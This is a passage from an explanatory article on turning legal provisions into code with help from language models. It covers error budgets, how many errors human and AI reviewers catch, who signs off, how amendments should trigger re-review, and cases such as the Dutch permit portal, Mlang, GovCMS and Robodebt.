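| Example | Rotor over 2 m | Notice of a turbine, unless chapter 3 requires a permit | Limit glare "as far as possible" |
| The model drafts | The requirement, the code and tests around the threshold | A list of exceptions and two separate encodings | Questions about the facts and arguments for each answer |
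| Software verifies | Quotation, version, units and test results | That each exception changes at least one result, and where the two encodings disagree | That somebody has addressed every factor the law lists |
| A lawyer decides | Which date counts and whether another provision changes the rule | Which rule prevails and what follows when a fact is missing | The reading, and the outcome in borderline cases |
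| The record contains | Provision, version and test results | The same, plus rejected readings and the reasons | The same, plus the facts and the decision-maker in each case |

One sentence of law may need a program, a model and a person. A program can count the 72 hours the GDPR allows for reporting a data breach, but the words "where feasible" and the exception for low-risk breaches need judgement. A company could have the program start the clock when somebody logs an incident, have a model draft the report, and have a named person record whether the exception applies. The program could alert a manager if nobody has decided after, say, 48 hours.

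Some provisions look simpler than they are. The Korean revenue ceiling is a plain number, but an addendum suspended it for some companies until 2018. A team should treat a provision as a simple threshold only after a lawyer has confirmed that no definition, reference or addendum changes how it applies.

Even then, somebody has to be responsible for the inputs. *Implementing Computational Law* attributes the success of tax software to numerical inputs, facts that are already digital, and evidence that links back to source documents. Illegal results still occur, mostly because people manipulate how real events are recorded in the accounts before the calculation starts.

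### An error budget

An error budget estimates how many mistakes will remain at the end. The figures here are invented. Suppose retrieval supplies the right law for 95% of 200 obligations, extraction gets 90% of those right, and encoding gets 90% of the remainder right. Then

200 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 154

obligations come through correctly and 46 don't. Retrieval causes 10 of the errors, extraction 19 and encoding 17. If a reviewer finds and fixes 80% of the 46, about 9 remain.

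Multiplying the rates assumes that errors are independent, so an obligation handled correctly at one step is no more likely than any other to be handled correctly at the next. In practice, a long provision full of cross-references probably causes trouble at every step. In the extreme case, the same 20 obligations would account for all the failures, leaving 180 correct results, compared with 50 errors and 150 correct results if no obligation failed at more than one step. Overlap between the steps therefore reduces the number of errors, but the remaining errors are in the hardest provisions, where a reviewer is also likely to go wrong. A reviewer who catches only half of those 20 leaves 10 errors, slightly more than the 9 left from the original 46.

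Errors can also be correlated across obligations. If 30 obligations use the same defined term and the model misreads the definition, all 30 may be wrong. If errors were independent, the total number of errors before review would usually fall between 34 and 58, but one shared mistake can push it well above that range. Correcting the definition fixes all 30, so it makes sense to review definitions first.

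A second model helps as a reviewer only if it catches errors the first one misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The experiment didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up if the systems' findings were pooled.

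Omissions increase the number of errors that remain after review. If the 10 retrieval failures and about half of the extraction failures are obligations missing from the list, a reviewer who sees only the list cannot catch these 20. Catching 80% of the other 26 leaves about 5, so about 25 errors remain instead of 9.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate is the least certain figure in the budget. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A review that caught 30% would miss 32 of the 46 errors. Lawyers and judges miss errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited cases that don't exist. The lawyer who filed it didn't notice, and the trial court relied on the cases in an order that an appeals court later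 vacated.

Help from a model can improve a review. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check debt claims that the debtors hadn't contested. Each claim had to meet seven legal requirements, such as that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. Half of the reviews came from students who also saw GPT-4.1's recommendations, with quotations that software had located in the case file. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. The published rates imply that they caught about 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for students without help. Accuracy improved most where the evidence was scattered over many pages.

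That is a better result than the physicians', but the 89 defects were in the creditors' papers, not in the model's output. The students caught most of the model's mistakes, but they also accepted some on points that unaided students got right.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. In the study, 34 undergraduates looked for flaws, such as ambiguous wording and contradictory numbers, in requirements for two simple video games. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT and one without. Detection scores were about 8% higher without ChatGPT, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and using it saved no time. Students who started with ChatGPT also improved less between the two sessions, by about 7% compared with 12% for those who started without it. Teams that train new reviewers should probably have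 them work unaided at first.

The difference between the two studies may come from how easily people could check the model's answer. A reader can compare a quotation with the case file in seconds, but judging whether a sentence really is ambiguous takes about as much thought as finding the ambiguity. This is consistent with earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task. Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. For example, a lawyer could list the exceptions in a provision before opening the model's list.

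Reviewers' expectations can also affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as the reviewer of drafts, 30% of which contained a defect. The model looked something up in all 40 reviews when the prompt gave the true rate, but in only 11 of 40 when the prompt gave the rate as 3%. By the study's own accounting, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later repairs. People may react differently, but a team should still tell its reviewers the error rate it has measured rather than the one a vendor advertises.

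A team can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many they find. The estimate is probably too high, since *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted defects can be easier to detect than natural ones.

Estimates of time saved vary even more than estimates of accuracy. In the test generation experiment by Xue and colleagues, the model-based method took less than half as long as the experts. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people spent 63% less time per error when they used a model to repair conflicting rules. That study had only two small groups, and it measured whether the conflicts were gone, not whether the repaired rules were right.

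### Who signs

The UK's data regulator has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*. Someone in the company must therefore be able to answer for each requirement, and one signature is rarely enough. A lawyer can sign for the reading of the law, and an engineer can sign for the match between the approved requirement and the code. Neither can accept the errors expected to remain under the budget. That decision belongs to the manager whose department will act on the program's answers and who would have to explain a breach to the regulator.

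Sign-off is of little use unless the reviewer has enough time to check. Worledge and colleagues estimate that lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. In 188 cases that the court had approved, they found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. A company that is short of lawyers' time would do better to automate fewer provisions than to have its lawyers spend less time checking each one.

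### What an amendment should trigger

Each requirement needs a link to the provisions it relies on, with their versions, and each test needs a link to its requirement. The Dutch decision models already have some of these links. As Graus describes, their files explicitly link to the legal articles behind them, so software can list the models that a change to an article might affect.

Suppose an amendment raises the rotor threshold in article 3.11 of the Dutch decree from 2 m to 3 m on 1 January 2028. A real amendment would involve much the same steps.

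1. Software reopens every requirement that cites article 3.11.
2. It then follows references and definitions to requirements that depend on the article without citing it. The duty to notify is in article 4.427, whose text hasn't changed, but the threshold determines who has the duty.
3. A lawyer reads the transitional provisions. Someone who plans to start a 2.5 m turbine on 10 January 2028 would have had to give notice by 13 December 2027 under the old rule. The new number alone doesn't settle whether that duty still existed in December.
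4. The engineer adds a new version of the rule with a start date and keeps the old one for earlier events.
5. The team reruns all its tests, which costs little. Cases from before 2028 should give the same answers as before, unless the amendment is retroactive. New cases should cover rotors of exactly 2 m, 2.5 m and exactly 3 m on both sides of the date.

The expected answers for the new cases must come from the law. If the team copies them from the new program's output, the tests will pass even when the program is wrong. If the check also serves as a target, the team should search for loopholes again, because a new threshold changes what is worth avoiding.

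The law can change without its text changing, as when the Dutch Council of State disapplied the turbine provisions for large wind farms. Court rulings, new official guidance and published corrections should therefore also trigger a review of the requirements, and someone has to watch for them.

A model can draft the list of affected requirements if it is given both the old and new texts, but its memory of the law is not a safe substitute. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, part of which had been changed by an amendment. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7%. Meta AI often applied the old rule, and its average confidence was 9.1 out of 10.

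### Encoded rules in use

In the Dutch permit portal, municipalities, water boards, provinces and the central government are each responsible for writing the questions about their own rules, according to *Wegwijzer veelgestelde vragen Omgevingsloket*, a government help page from Aan de slag met de Omgevingswet. Several authorities may have rules for the same location, so the portal shows which authority each question comes from.

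The French tax authority already had its income tax rules in code, but the code was ageing and the authority was losing the staff who understood it. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents Mlang, a replacement for the software that turns those rules into a working program. Mlang is a separate project from the legal programming language Catala. Its developers reconstructed how the old system behaved, then checked Mlang against the authority's private tests. When the paper appeared, the authority was moving its production system to Mlang. The project is a useful precedent for maintaining encoded law, which can stay in use after the people who know the reasons behind it have left.

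In Australia, GovCMS ran a 12-month pilot with 14 projects in 12 agencies. A contractor, Salsa Digital, wrote the code with subject experts from the agencies. The results GovCMS lists include a calculator of final payments for parliamentary staff, an eligibility checker for hearing services and a tool that shows whether a tobacco import needs a permit. The system went into production on 27 August 2026, according to The Drop Times' *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production* (2026). Its first production use is to check whether an agency is eligible to join GovCMS, so a mistake would inconvenience an agency but not deprive a citizen of a benefit.

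### Robodebt

Another Australian scheme did cost citizens money. From 2015, the government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system relied on simple arithmetic rather than a language model, and it applied the wrong legal rule.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but Robodebt often took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of income for each fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and could demand money they didn't owe. They then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

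In 2019 the Federal Court declared a debt based on this method unlawful, and the government later refunded hundreds of thousands of debts. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the Royal Commission's July 2023 report as documenting a case where automated decisions caused large-scale harm without adequate legal control.

A reviewer who compared the program with its specification would have found that it worked as designed. A single test case with uneven earnings would have exposed the error if someone had worked out the expected answer from the statute. But the person who signs off must still be willing to stop the program when a test fails.

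### Optimists and sceptics

In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, published in the online publication Lawfare, Jason Healey and Benjamin Pearl (2026) argue for much wider automation. They argue that companies face a "harmonization tax" because cybersecurity rules are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome. They still want better rules, but think it has "never been less important" to harmonise them, because AI can do much of the work. They expect the biggest gains with duplicative and burdensome rules, and think most of these gains wouldn't need the most advanced AI agents.

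Another article in Lawfare quotes estimates that some large firms may spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budget on submitting compliance reports. Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, describes how AI could reduce this cost. A company would describe its security measures once in a machine-readable format, and AI would match them to each regulator's requirements and write the separate reports. Healey says AI has cut the work on first drafts of incident reports at Google by just over half.

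Healey doesn't expect this to fix vague rules. The Pentagon once told contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner", and a company that took a month could have learned only afterwards that the Pentagon expected a week. Healey suggests changing the evidence that companies show regulators. Netflix deliberately switches off parts of its own systems to practise recovering, and a company that does this could show a regulator that it had handled ten outages that day. Healey discloses being on the advisory board of a company that sells continuous security testing.

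Sceptics worry mainly about what a draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewing AI-written legal work can't discharge a lawyer's duty even in principle, because nothing in the draft points to a missing authority or fact, so the only way to find the omission is to redo the work. The paper adds that statistics don't help, since a legal document is a single piece of writing and not a sample from a known set. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that error rates of a few percent are low enough to escape a reviewer's attention in any one document, but the errors add up over thousands. Having another AI check the output isn't enough, because somebody must then establish that the checker is right.

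The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Healey and Pearl are mainly concerned with reporting the same facts to several regulators, where the company already knows what it does and a model only has to match it to the right clauses. That is easier than interpreting a new law, but models in the Chalmers experiment still usually failed to find the right clause of the ENISA guidance, even with retrieval. If a company reuses a wrong match across its reports, every regulator receives the same error.

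The sceptics' argument about omissions is strong for a legal brief, which can draw on any case ever decided, but weaker for a regulation, which has a known number of provisions. A lawyer can reread a random sample of the provisions the model rejected. If the model rejected 400 and the lawyer finds 2 missed duties in a sample of 100, the best estimate is 8 missed duties in all, though with so few finds the true number could easily be twice that. Rereading the sample takes a quarter of the work of rereading all 400. Sampling doesn't cover duties that come from guidelines or court decisions, because nobody has a complete list of those to sample from.
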